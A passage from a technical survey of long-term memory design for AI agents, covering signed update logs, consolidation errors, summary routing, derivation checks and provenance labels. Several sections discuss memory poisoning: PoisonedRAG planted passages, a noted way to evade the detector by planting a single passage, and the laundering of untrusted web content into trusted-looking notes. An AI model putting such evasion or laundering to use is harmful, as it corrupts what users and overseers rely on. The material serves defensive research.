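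Unlike a stored total, a log also lets the team correct a mistake without hiding it. Suppose the assistant records a release as a success on Friday, and on Monday the team finds that it corrupted some data. The software appends a correction with both dates. It can then compute the strength the note had over the weekend, which explains what the assistant did, and the strength it should have had. Likewise, if the team comes to distrust its update rule, it can run a new rule over the old entries and compare the results.

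*AMV-L* (2026), a design for managing agent memories over long periods, distinguishes between items that the software considered or selected during retrieval and items that it put into the prompt. The log should record these two kinds of use separately, and keep both separate from the outcome. If the log records all three as "accessed", nobody can later apply a rule that rewards only success. Even a careful log of outcomes can't show which item made the difference. If two notes are in the context when a release goes well, both may get credit even though the assistant relied on only one.

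The log must also contain whatever else the calculation depends on, such as the settings, the code version and any random numbers. ACT-R models often add random noise to activation, and a reviewer needs the original random numbers to reproduce a particular ranking. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* lets a builder set the noise to zero.

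Recomputing everything from the first entry gets slower as the log grows. For rules that need only the last value, such as those of Zhu and colleagues or Lai, the software can save occasional checkpoints and apply only the later entries. With the exact ACT-R formula, the checkpoint has to include the times of past uses rather than a single number, because each use fades at its own pace.

### MutMem: a signature for every change

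A log shows what changed, but someone with access to the database could edit the log and the strength together. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, tackles this problem with a system that signs every change of weight and keeps the memory itself whatever its weight. The update rule is

w′ = clip(w × exp(0.2 × tanh(sum of outcomes)))

where w is the current weight and each outcome is +1 or −1. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, so a single update can raise a weight by at most 22% or lower it by at most 18%. "Clip" keeps the result between 0.1 and 3.0. Because the minimum is above zero, a memory with a terrible record becomes harder to retrieve but never disappears. Outcomes do not lose influence with age.

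Suppose a note starts at 1.0, helps twice and then misleads.

| Outcome | Sum so far | tanh of the sum | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| +1 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.64 |

The weight goes up after the bad outcome because the direction of each change depends on the whole sum, which is still positive, rather than on the latest event. A second bad outcome would bring the sum to zero and leave the weight at 1.64, and only a third would lower it. The effect is stronger after a longer run of successes. Six successes raise the weight from 1.0 to the maximum of 3.0, and six failures after that leave it there.

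A weight that rises in response to failure is hard to defend, though some persistence is reasonable, since one bad result shouldn't undo a long good record. Saidi does not present the rule as the paper's contribution, and a builder could replace it while keeping Saidi's method of record-keeping. Because all the outcomes are on record, the builder could also calculate what another rule would have done. For example, if each success multiplied the weight by exp(0.2) and each failure by exp(−0.2), the same three events would give weights of 1.22, 1.49 and 1.22.

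A change of weight goes through these steps:

1. The software records the signed outcome, computes the new weight and rounds it to a whole number of thousandths. Whole numbers avoid the small rounding differences that could make two programs compute different fingerprints for the same weight.
2. It adds an entry about the change to the memory's history, linked by a hash to the entry before.
3. A system identity called the housekeeper, the only one allowed to change weights, signs the company, the memory, the old weight, the new weight and the fingerprint of that entry.
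4. The database checks the signature and checks that the old weight matches the live one. It then stores the transition and updates the live weight together, so that neither can happen alone.

If the rounded weight is unchanged, the software keeps the outcome but adds no transition. The database also forbids forks, so each transition can have at most one successor. Without this rule, an operator could continue the same history in two ways, raising the weight in one and lowering it in the other, and show each reviewer whichever version suited the operator.

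One verifier runs inside the database, and a second program can check the exported records independently. Both follow the chain from its first entry and check the fingerprints, signatures and final weight. As Saidi describes them, they do not recompute the weight from the outcomes. Saidi argues that a single authorised step can take a weight from any permitted value to any other. If the housekeeper signed a jump from 1.0 to 3.0 with no outcomes to support it, the chain would still pass both checks. A reviewer who wants to know whether the system followed its own rule also has to recompute the weight, which can be done from the stored outcomes.

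### What the signatures cost and what they catch

Saidi timed 20 signed transitions on one machine. Each took an average of 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes of storage. A system that makes a million updates a day would add about 0.97 gigabytes a day, or about 350 gigabytes a year, and would spend about 82 minutes a day on the updates if it ran them one after another. A business system could handle this. Actual storage use would be higher, because the 966 bytes cover only the two rows that document a transition, not database indexes or outcome records. Saidi did not time an unsigned version, so we don't know how much of the 4.9 milliseconds is due to the signatures.

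In the tamper tests, Saidi first tried to get the database to accept improper changes: direct edits, proofs borrowed from another memory or company, updates that started from an outdated weight, weights outside the limits, and forks. The database rejected all of them. Saidi then altered a test database directly, changing a stored transition, a signature, a live weight, and the record of which key was valid. The verifier detected each alteration. The designer had thought of all these attacks, and an outside team might think of others.

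On LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, the system answered 459 correctly (91.8%), as judged by a language model. It did worst on questions about users' preferences, answering 22 of 30 correctly. The score shows that an agent memory can keep this sort of record and still answer well. Saidi reports no run with the weight updates turned off, so the score doesn't show whether strengthening helps.

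Like any signed log, the scheme depends on keeping the signing key secret, and here that key belongs to the housekeeper. Anyone who steals it can sign false changes until someone revokes it. A reviewer can detect changes a database administrator has made to the log only with a trusted copy of the public key and the other reference material, all kept elsewhere.

MutMem also can't delete individual memories. Deleting anything requires purging the entire store, which is awkward if one person asks to have their data erased.

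### Labelling a bad memory instead of deleting it

A memory's weight reflects how useful it has been, and a planted falsehood may look useful for a long time. MutMem therefore keeps a second signed chain for each memory, which records labels such as "unverified", "poison likely" and "poison refuted". Adding a label doesn't change the memory's text or its older labels, so a reviewer can see when the system first marked a memory as suspect and whether it later reversed that judgment.

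Saidi tested the labels with material from PoisonedRAG, an attack in which someone plants passages written to make a model give a particular wrong answer. The test used 100 questions, with five planted passages for each. The detector looks for several passages from one session that share an unusual opening resembling a question. The first passage of each group looked harmless when it arrived, because the others had not arrived yet. Once they did, the software added a "poison likely" label to the first one as well, and by the end all 500 passages had the label. The history still shows when the first passage counted as unverified, which a reviewer would need to know to judge any answer given during that time.

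To isolate the effect of the labels, Saidi ran the same questions under four policies, with and without the planted passages.

| Policy | Questions with a planted passage in the top five results | Correct without the attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels | 94 of 100 | 71% | 40% |
| Use stored labels | 0 of 100 | 68% | 65% |
| Also check for suspicious wording at query time | 0 of 100 | 68% | 71% |
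| Also withhold suspect passages from the model | 0 of 100 | 69% | 69% |

The stored labels removed every planted passage from the top five and raised accuracy under attack by 25 percentage points, so the later defences had no planted passages left to remove. The second and third policies sent the model identical prompts for all 200 runs, so the difference between 65% and 71% is just variation in the model's answers. The 25-point gain is far larger than this variation, whereas the drop from 71% to 68% without an attack is well within it.

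Saidi had calibrated the detector on these same 100 questions, and states that the result does not show how it would handle unseen material. The design also suggests a gap, because a single passage with a suspicious opening stays "unverified". An attacker who planted one passage instead of five would therefore avoid the lasting label. False alarms were rare, at 4 of 18,808 clean memories, but this rate was also measured on the calibration material.

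The human check of the answers in the main poisoning run was not independent, because Saidi, the paper's only author, reviewed all 200 after failing to find an outside reviewer. Saidi did not see which answers came from the attacked runs or how the model had judged them. Saidi's judgments matched the model's on 193 answers, and Saidi accepted the other seven, which the model had rejected.

So the ablation is good evidence that a system that can recognise poisoned memories can keep them for later study without using them in its answers, but it is weak evidence about how well a system can recognise them.

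### When retrieval feeds on itself

If retrieval strengthens a memory, and stronger memories are easier to retrieve, then a memory that gains an early lead can extend it without becoming more useful. Keeping a record of each change doesn't prevent this.

Lebiere and Best describe this in an ACT-R model that is repeatedly asked to retrieve any one of a set of memories that start with equal activation. The first retrieval raises the activation of whichever memory the model happened to pick, so the model picks it again, and soon it retrieves nothing else. *Regulating Ruminative Web-browsing Based on the Counterbalance Modeling Approach* (2021), which uses an ACT-R model to show people product images from their browsing history, notes that base-level activation alone would make the browser repeat one item.

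The remedy that Lebiere and Best propose is to subtract a penalty for very recent use:

B = ln(t_1^−d + … + t_n^−d) − ln(1 + (t_last / t_s)^−d_s)

Here t_last is the time since the latest use, and t_s and d_s set how long the penalty lasts. With their preferred values, t_s = 10 and d_s = 1, the activation of the memory from the earlier example with uses 1, 4 and 16 units ago falls from 0.56 to −1.84. The one with three uses about 16 units ago falls only from −0.29 to −0.77, so it now ranks first. In a simulation with ten memories and up to 1,000 retrievals, the model alternated among the memories and gradually came to retrieve some more often than others, but none dominated. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) describes another approach, which gives each new use only enough weight to bring activation to a set target.

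Both remedies prevent runaway strengthening, but neither accounts for whether a memory should be retrieved. The penalty could also hinder an agent during a task. An assistant that has just used the note about database tests may well need it again in the next step, when the formula ranks it lower.

Counting outcomes instead of retrievals is better, because a memory that keeps misleading the agent will eventually lose strength, but it doesn't help memories that are never used. Suppose the release assistant has two notes on how to schedule tests, both at strength 1.0, and the software puts only the stronger one in the context, breaking the tie in favour of note A. After six successes, MutMem's rule would put note A at 3.0 while note B is still at 1.0. Note B may give better advice, but it has no outcomes, and its lower strength will keep it from getting any. Verifying the log would not detect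 this problem, because every entry would be true and every signature valid.

A similar thing happens when software sets memories aside. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11% to 67% of memories in its final stores were inactive, depending on the setting. The system keeps these memories but excludes them from retrieval. This helps reviewers, who can still read them, but an inactive memory can't gain new evidence in its favour while it is excluded.

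Lai's rule avoids the loop differently. It raises a memory's weight when the memory resembles the query, whether or not the software retrieves it, so a high weight doesn't produce further increases. But the weight then measures how often a topic comes up, so a wrong note on a popular topic gains as much weight as a right one.

A log can at least reveal the loop if it records which memories the software considered but didn't use. In the example, it would show that the software chose note A six times and never tried note B, though it was available each time. Finding out which is better requires trying note B. The software could occasionally add a randomly chosen lower-ranked note to the context and mark that entry as a trial, so that a later comparison can use only the trials. Some trials will make the assistant perform worse. That may be acceptable for a release schedule. Where it isn't, the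 team could run the trials on a copy of the system, using past tasks.

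## Summarising experience without losing the evidence

Changing a note's strength doesn't change its text, but many agents also rewrite the text. After fifty releases, the release assistant would have fifty long, unedited logs of commands, error messages and conversations, and its builder might prefer a page of advice. Consolidation means rewriting many raw records like these into fewer, more general memories, usually with a language model.

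### Why agents consolidate, and what they lose

One reason to summarise experience is that the system then has less text to read. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, tested a memory system on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The system read an average of 7,398 tokens per question when it always consulted the raw conversations, and 260 when it used only summaries.

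The other reason is transfer to new tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents used memories from other kinds of programming task. An agent that received the log of an earlier task copied its commands exactly, and they failed because the new task had a different set-up. General insights transferred better because they guided the agent without specifying the details.

Summarising loses detail. Zhu, Chen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that condenses "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". If the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the memory no longer holds the answer, and nothing in it shows that anything is missing. They call this the write-before-query barrier, because the software selects what to keep before anyone knows the question. A longer summary reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it, since there are always more possible histories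 than summaries of a fixed length. On LoCoMo, the summaries-only version got 378 of 1,540 questions wrong. Missing information caused 41% of these errors, and wording that was too general, such as "her home country" for "Sweden", caused another 29%.

Some designs later rewrite their summaries. In *RecMem* (2026), a language model merges new exchanges into the closest existing summary, which keeps the store compact. An error in one version of a summary can then carry over into every later version.

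### What repeated rewriting does to an agent

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Their clearest experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to a new grid. The change might be to keep the largest shape and erase the rest. The researchers generated the puzzles by combining six ways of selecting shapes with seven things to do with them, so they knew which puzzles belonged together.

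In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without any memory. In the one-pass condition, it read all the solutions in one update. In the streaming condition, it read one solution at a time and revised its lessons after each. It then tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its context. After ten rounds, it solved 18 with the one-pass lessons and 10 with the streamed ones.

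The paper's abstract gives GPT-5.4's failure rate as 54%, but its introduction gives 46%. The model still solved ten of the 19 problems (53%), and it averaged 55.8% correct over ten repeats of the streaming condition. So 54% is roughly the share it solved, and it failed on about 46%.

The repeats also narrowed the gap between the two conditions from 42 points to 14, with the one-pass condition averaging 70.0%. The starting figure of 100% is partly a result of selection, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. The paper reports no repeated runs of these 19 puzzles without memory.

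A larger repeat does include that baseline. It used 33 puzzles that, according to the paper, GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, and it again ran everything ten times.

| Memory | Average share solved per run | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the stream | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

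After one pass, the average success rate had barely changed, at 55.1%, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time (55.1 × 33 / 22), far more reliably than before. The average doesn't show that the lessons helped it solve some puzzles and kept it from solving others. After ten passes, its success rate on the 20 puzzles it could still solve had fallen to about 64%.

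The memory had filled up with advice that was wrong but confidently stated. This was not catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, because the weights never changed and no new kind of task arrived.

Zhang and colleagues also let a coding agent inspect, rewrite and delete the notes in its memory as it chose. They ran the agent on each of four models and tested it at intervals on 50 puzzles.

| Model | Solved without memory | Best score | Score after 400 steps |
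|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40, at step 32 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29, at step 64 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22, at step 64 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20, at step 128 | 9 |

The best of several scores is partly luck, so some decline from it is likely even if the memory is stable. GLM 5.2's fall from 22 to 11 is harder to explain by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it, so the study doesn't show that self-managed memory always becomes useless.

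Two further checks narrow down the explanation. Prompt length alone did little harm, as padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than four points. An automatic search for better instructions raised the score with a degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best instructions told the model to treat any lesson "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule".

### Keeping the episodes

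For a builder, the study's most useful comparison is between memory that stores written lessons and memory that stores the original solutions. On new puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with the unedited earlier solutions in its context. With lessons that it had revised after every puzzle, it scored 43.2% after 400 steps. An agent that could keep, delete or consolidate its episodes mostly kept them, and it did as well or better when the researchers switched consolidation off.

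The result was similar in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with records of past attempts. With each of three published methods that distil lessons, it succeeded on between 57% and 75%. Scores were closer on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, where a method that distils lessons came first for two of the four models.

In both simulations, though, a language model condensed each past attempt before the software stored it. Those results therefore support keeping episodes separate, but they are not evidence against summarising each one. Only the puzzle experiment tested unedited solutions.

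Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the updating causes the damage by restricting what the model could see or do at each update.

| How GPT-5.4 updates its lessons | New puzzles solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Adds, deletes and rewrites | 43.2% |
| Only adds, with the old lessons in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes, but never edits | 64.0% |
| Only adds, without seeing the old lessons | 70.0% |
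| Writes no lessons and keeps the solutions | 76.6% |

The paper calls in-place rewriting the most damaging single step. Forbidding it while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points. But hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones gained nearly as much (20.0 points), so flawed lessons also seem to do harm by influencing later ones. The last 6.6 points are probably lost because the model leaves out detail when it first writes a lesson.

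Hiding the old lessons is impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. In a version that processed eight puzzles at a time, the store grew to nearly five times as many entries and eventually no longer fit in the context. The approach in the middle row is more practical. It is also easier to review, because an entry that nobody edits has only one version to check. The software can drop an entry from what the agent reads and still keep it in the history.

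### Three ways that lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues trace the faulty lessons to three causes. The first is that the model groups experiences that don't belong together. When it could keep episodes, it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six kinds of puzzle. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged different kinds. In one run, ten passes over the 19 puzzles left a single entry, about finding a frame and hollowing out the shapes inside it. GPT-5.4 followed that entry on a new puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour, and failed on all ten test grids. It solved all ten without memory.

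A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, rewrote a good memory 200 times. An early item explained that the agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it in the fridge or sink. By the end, that advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 items opened with advice to light the target with a desk lamp, which is relevant to only one test task in six. The strongest agent tested with this memory fell from 41 successes out of 48 to 22, three more than without memory.

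The third cause is narrow experience. When all the puzzles followed one strategy, the model's lessons fitted those exact puzzles and failed on simple variations.

The researchers could diagnose the puzzle memories because their software had saved a copy of each memory after every update and recorded which older entries and solutions went into each new entry. They traced one entry about frames back to its first version, which gave instructions for mirroring shapes. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and a still later one replaced recolouring with moving the shapes.

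### TierMem: summaries that lead back to the source

Zhu, Chen and colleagues designed TierMem to get most of the savings of summaries without giving up the raw record. It works as follows:

1. The software adds each message to a page, with its time and speaker. At about 1,000 tokens it closes the page, gives it a permanent identifier and never changes it again.
2. A language model summarises the page, and the software stores the result with a link to the page.
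3. When a question arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant summaries. A small model called the router decides whether they are enough to answer it.
4. If they are, the system answers from the summaries. If not, it opens the linked pages, and can then search all the summaries and pages up to three times.
5. A language model extracts facts from the pages, with a quotation for each. Ordinary software matches the quotations to pages, so the model can't invent a page number.
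6. In an optional step called verified write-back, the system turns these facts into new summaries or merges them into old ones, with links to the pages.

During training, the router gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. It loses 0.1 for opening the pages, and another 0.4 if it didn't need to open them. A builder who worries more about missed details than about the extra reading could change these numbers.

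The table compares the routed system with the two simpler versions on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval, the chat-history benchmark. Token counts are input tokens per question, including the router's input.

| Version | LoCoMo accuracy | LoCoMo tokens | LongMemEval accuracy | LongMemEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
| Router | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
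| Raw pages always | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

The paper's headline result on LoCoMo is an accuracy of 0.851, against 0.873 for raw pages, with 54.1% fewer input tokens. The saving falls to 46% when the 584 tokens that the router reads per question are included. On LongMemEval, the saving is 33% and accuracy drops by 5.6 points. The model that graded the LoCoMo answers was instructed to be "generous", so it may have accepted some vague answers, which summaries tend to produce.

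On LoCoMo, the router opened the pages for 39% of questions, including 71.7% of the hard cases, where the pages could supply the answer but the summaries could not. In the other 28.3% of hard cases, the user gets an answer based on a summary that lacks the necessary fact, and it looks like any other answer. A builder should therefore log the router's decision with each answer, so that a reviewer can at least find the ones that rest on summaries alone.

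The version with links between summaries and pages scored 85.1%, compared with 83.6% for a version that searched all the pages by keyword. The difference is about 23 questions out of 1,540, and some of it may be chance. When both versions opened the pages, the linked one got six more answers right. But it also got six more right when both answered from summaries, where the links play no part. A better reason to use links is that a reviewer can go straight from a summary to the page behind it, although the links don't show whether the summary left anything out.

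The main tests ran without write-back, so Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested it separately by asking the same 1,540 questions three times and updating the summaries between rounds. The number of questions the system answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,245, average token use fell from 3,958 to 2,419, and accuracy stayed about the same (85.1%, then 84.5%). Repeating identical questions is the most favourable test possible, because the new summaries cover exactly what will be asked next.

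The check before write-back is also weaker than "verified" suggests. A language model picks out the candidate facts that are relevant to the question, specific and "factually grounded", but its prompt doesn't include the source pages. When a quotation matches no page, the software uses shared keywords to choose a link. The paper also doesn't mention keeping a copy of the earlier wording when write-back merges a fact into an old summary, so a reviewer might not know what the agent relied on last month.

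### Letting the details fade

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, argue that an agent works better if old details fade from view. When their agent, Hippocam, finishes a piece of work, a language model replaces the messages about it with a short account of the results. As the history grows, the model condenses older accounts again, together with newer ones. It divides them into narrative (what the agent did) and knowledge (what turned out to be true). The model's instructions include the line, "The narrative decays with each fold; knowledge survives."

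In one ALFWorld run, the first account of the agent placing a remote control included the location. A later account listed the task only as done, and after that the episode disappeared from the narrative. Meanwhile, a lesson about using the desk lamp was confirmed with different objects.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. On ToolBench, where an agent has to pick the right software tool for a request, Hippocam scored 78.7%, compared with 65.7% when the software cut off old context instead of condensing it. Hippocam's accuracy also rose from 76.0% on the first 150 tasks to 81.3% on the next 150, whereas the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study got worse. The tasks and methods were different and each result comes from a single run, so this doesn't refute their finding. But it does suggest that repeated rewriting need not be harmful when the software waits until work is finished and keeps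 the originals available.

Hippocam keeps the messages it condenses. Each condensed message sits above the messages it replaced, in a tree that the agent can open one layer at a time. When Zeng and colleagues removed the agent's access to the tree, its accuracy on 100 questions about revised facts fell from 41% to 27%. Details fade only from the context, so a reviewer can still read the original messages and the intermediate summaries. The details that faded from the context were mainly narrative. On ToolBench, 95.8% of the knowledge items with no sign of use stayed the same from one consolidation to the next.

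Finding the evidence for a particular item could still be slow. The model is instructed to "remove the learning narrative" from knowledge, and the links run from a whole condensed message to everything it replaced. To find the source of the desk lamp lesson, a reviewer would have to search a whole branch of the tree.

If a builder copied the fading but discarded the tree, reviewers could no longer check much of this. They couldn't establish whether or where the agent had put the remote control. The desk lamp lesson would remain, but nobody could count the attempts it came from or see whether any had failed.

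### Choosing what to keep and what to read

What to store and what the agent reads are separate decisions, and storing text costs far less than reading it. Suppose an agent logs a million tokens a day. At about four characters per token, this is 4 megabytes of text a day, or 1.5 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. At the price that Zeng and colleagues use, about 30 cents per million tokens, reading one day's log to answer a question would cost 30 cents. Reading a year's log would cost about $109, if a model could take in that much at once. Storage cost is therefore rarely a good reason to discard text logs, though privacy may be.

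A raw log still needs the fields described earlier, and Ding and colleagues find that agents seldom record them.

Keeping only raw records is sensible while the history is short, or when new tasks closely resemble old ones and the software can retrieve a few similar episodes. Raw records are also the baseline any consolidation method should beat. As the history grows, the right episode becomes harder to find, and the agent has to work out the general lesson afresh each time. Despite their results, Zhang and colleagues don't think raw episodes can be the long-term solution.

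Linked summaries suit long histories in which questions depend on particular details, such as a customer's support record. They add a model call for each page, plus a router if the builder uses one. Some answers will rest on summaries that lack the necessary fact. Where that could be dangerous, as with the peanut allergy, the system should always open the source. *MemFit* (2026) describes a stricter design that never merges, rewrites or deletes a stored exchange. It uses two-sentence summaries only to find the right stretch of conversation. If a fact changes, the store keeps both versions with their dates, and the agent must resolve the contradiction when it reads them.

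Consolidation is worth its risks mainly when lessons must carry over to new kinds of task, and then it helps to wait until several experiences have accumulated. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2% when the model had to update its lessons after every puzzle, 47.8% after every eight and 59.0% after every 32. Larger batches make it easier to see which experiences belong together, but even batches of 32 fell well short of the 76.6% for unedited solutions. Waiting also delays each lesson and gives the model more to read at each update. Hippocam waits until enough finished work has accumulated, but condensing the older history still made up 34% of the cost on ToolBench.

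The release assistant could keep all fifty logs and read the few most similar ones before each release. Its builder might let it write a general lesson only after several failures of the same kind. The lesson would be a new entry that lists the logs it is based on.

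## Checking that a derived memory follows from its sources

Suppose the assistant's first general lesson is "releases fail because nobody runs the database tests", and it cites logs 12, 31 and 44 as its sources. In all three logs, nobody ran the tests and the release failed, but a full disk caused the failures in logs 31 and 44. Only log 12 supports the claim that skipping the tests caused the failure. A reviewer who checks only that the links lead to real logs will miss this error.

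Wang and colleagues would call such a link a "candidate", meaning that content may have passed from the source into the claim, but nobody has established that the source supports it. Before relying on the lesson, a reviewer needs to know that it follows from the logs and that the agent is allowed to act on what they contain. A lesson that accurately summarizes a lie in the logs would meet only the first condition.

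### Breaking a memory into its claims

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, September 2026) introduced DerivAudit, a method for testing whether a memory follows from the conversations that came before it. The paper's example is the memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". To support it, the history has to show that the user has a new job, that the user moved to Boston, that both have already happened, and that the job was the reason for the move. If the user mentioned the move and the job in separate conversations and never connected them, the memory as a whole is unsupported. Formally, evidence E supports a memory with claims o_1, …, o_J only if E supports every o_j.

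DerivAudit judges each memory twice. The first time, it uses only the passages that the writing model cited. The second time, it also uses up to 12 passages that a keyword search finds in the earlier history, for a maximum of 16 in total. It excludes anything said after the agent wrote the memory. Older memories from the same history don't count as independent evidence, because one summary of a conversation can't corroborate another.

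Liu and Zhao applied this to 400 unedited memories, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem-Medium, a benchmark for false memories. The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem-Medium memories. For about 60% of the insufficiently cited memories in each set, the wider history contained the missing support, so those memories were sound but their source lists were incomplete. Between 17% and 21% of the memories in each set remained unsupported.

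Models also produced the reference labels. Two instances assessed each claim, a third settled disagreements, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels. A keyword search can miss evidence, so an "unsupported" label doesn't quite prove that the sources lack support for the claim. Liu and Zhao left nine of the 400 memories out of the later tests because those memories had no settled label.

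Checking a memory against more of the history can also reveal an error. In one case, the agent wrote that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. The conversation mentioned learning the violin, but the four months referred to playing the piano. The memory passed when DerivAudit checked only its citations and failed when it checked more of the history. In another case, a memory described a woman as "actively building" a sports academy when, according to the history, she aspired to set one up.

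### What verifiers let through

An agent could run a check like this before saving each memory. Liu and Zhao tested three open models, Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, as verifiers on the 391 memories with settled labels. The history supported 313 of these memories and didn't support the other 78.

| Verifier | What it received | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
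| Qwen | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | Wider history and a list of claims | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma | Wider history and a list of claims | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama | Wider history and a list of claims | 88.5% | 97.4% |

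All three verifiers admitted most of the unsupported memories, from 59% to almost 90%. The wider history did help with sound memories that had incomplete citations. Gemma kept 58.0% of these when given only the citations and 95.5% when given the wider history too. But the extra evidence alone also led Gemma and Llama to admit more unsupported memories.

Even the best result in the table is a modest improvement on having no verifier. Gemma with a list of claims would admit 294 of the supported memories and 46 of the unsupported ones. The share of unsupported memories in the store would fall from 20% to about 14%, and the agent would lose 19 supported memories. Larger models may do better, but Liu and Zhao didn't test any.

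### The distributed-evidence paradox

To find out why more evidence made a verifier worse at catching errors, Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of examples, each with a valid and an invalid memory. They placed the relevant passages either together or far apart in the history. When the passages were far apart, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid memories when it judged each one as a whole and 11.4% when it used a list of claims.

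They call this the distributed-evidence paradox. A verifier can't require a single passage to support the whole memory, because many valid memories combine facts from several conversations. But if it accepts combined evidence, a few plausible facts can make an invented connection look sound. The assistant's lesson about database tests has this problem. Each additional log of a skipped test or failed release makes the "because" in the lesson more convincing, even if none of the logs establishes the cause.

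Two control experiments support this explanation. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, in the same positions, Qwen accepted 0–10% of the invalid memories instead of 65–88%, depending on the checking method. When they removed all the evidence for the key connection in a valid memory, 88–100% of the verdicts changed to rejection. So Qwen could use distant passages, and the length of the text wasn't the main problem.

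Checking a memory's facts one at a time misses unsupported connections between them, because the facts themselves are true. On another set of 512 constructed examples, Gemma detected 93.7% of unsupported connections when it judged the whole memory and none when it checked the facts separately. Stating the connection as its own claim and checking every claim separately raised Gemma's detection rate to 98.7%, but the share of valid memories it kept, among those that drew on several passages, fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. With the same method, Qwen's detection rate fell from 60.8% to 29.1%.

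Another drawback of stricter checking is that it can reject a memory whose claims are all true. If a verifier recognised each true claim 95% of the time, independently, a memory with five true claims would pass all five checks only 77% of the time. Liu and Zhao tested for a similar effect by adding four true claims to the list the verifier had to check, without changing the memory. Qwen's acceptance rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. The extra claims came from other memories of the same conversation, but the verifier was shown the same evidence as before, so some of the drop may be reasonable if those passages didn't cover the extra claims.

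Rejecting a good memory can do as much harm as keeping a bad one. On questions that depended on a particular memory, distorting it raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it by 93 to 99.5 points. Instead of rejecting a doubtful memory, a builder could keep and label it, as MutMem does with suspected poison, and record the verifier's verdict and version. A later reviewer could then repeat the check with a better model.

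### When the source is the problem

Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's web page about release procedures and saves an accurate summary in its own words. DerivAudit would pass the summary, because it follows from the page. Weeks later the assistant retrieves the summary, which looks like any other note it has written. It might then act on advice it would have distrusted on the original page.

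The note's signature is valid because the assistant did write it, but the signature doesn't show where the content came from. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses "laundering" to describe losing track of content's untrusted origin. Laundering can also happen when a trusted tool passes on outside content, or when several untrusted items seem to confirm one another.

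Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, published a defence in May 2026 that keeps the origin attached. MemLineage works as follows:

1. The software gives each entry a trust label from 0 to 3. Content from the user gets 0 and outside content such as a web page gets 3. Labels 1 and 2 are for memories derived from trusted and untrusted material. The writer signs the entry, label included, and the software adds it to a Merkle log.
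2. When the agent writes a new memory, the software links it to the entries that were in the context at the time, called its parents. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much that parent influenced the new memory.
3. The new memory takes the highest, and so riskiest, label among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ.
4. When the agent later retrieves the memory, the software checks the signature and displays the label next to the text.
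5. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code, a gate checks the labels of the memories behind it. The gate may allow the action, refuse it, ask the user, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

In symbols, the rule in step 3 is

label(c) = max { label(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

where p ranges over the parents of the new memory c, and w(p, c) is the weight of the link. Suppose the assistant writes a note from the web page, with label 3 and weight 0.6, and an engineer's message, with label 0 and weight 0.9. If τ is 0.3, both parents count and the note gets label 3. If τ is 0.7, only the message counts and the note gets label 0. A higher threshold therefore gives weaker protection, which is easy to get backwards.

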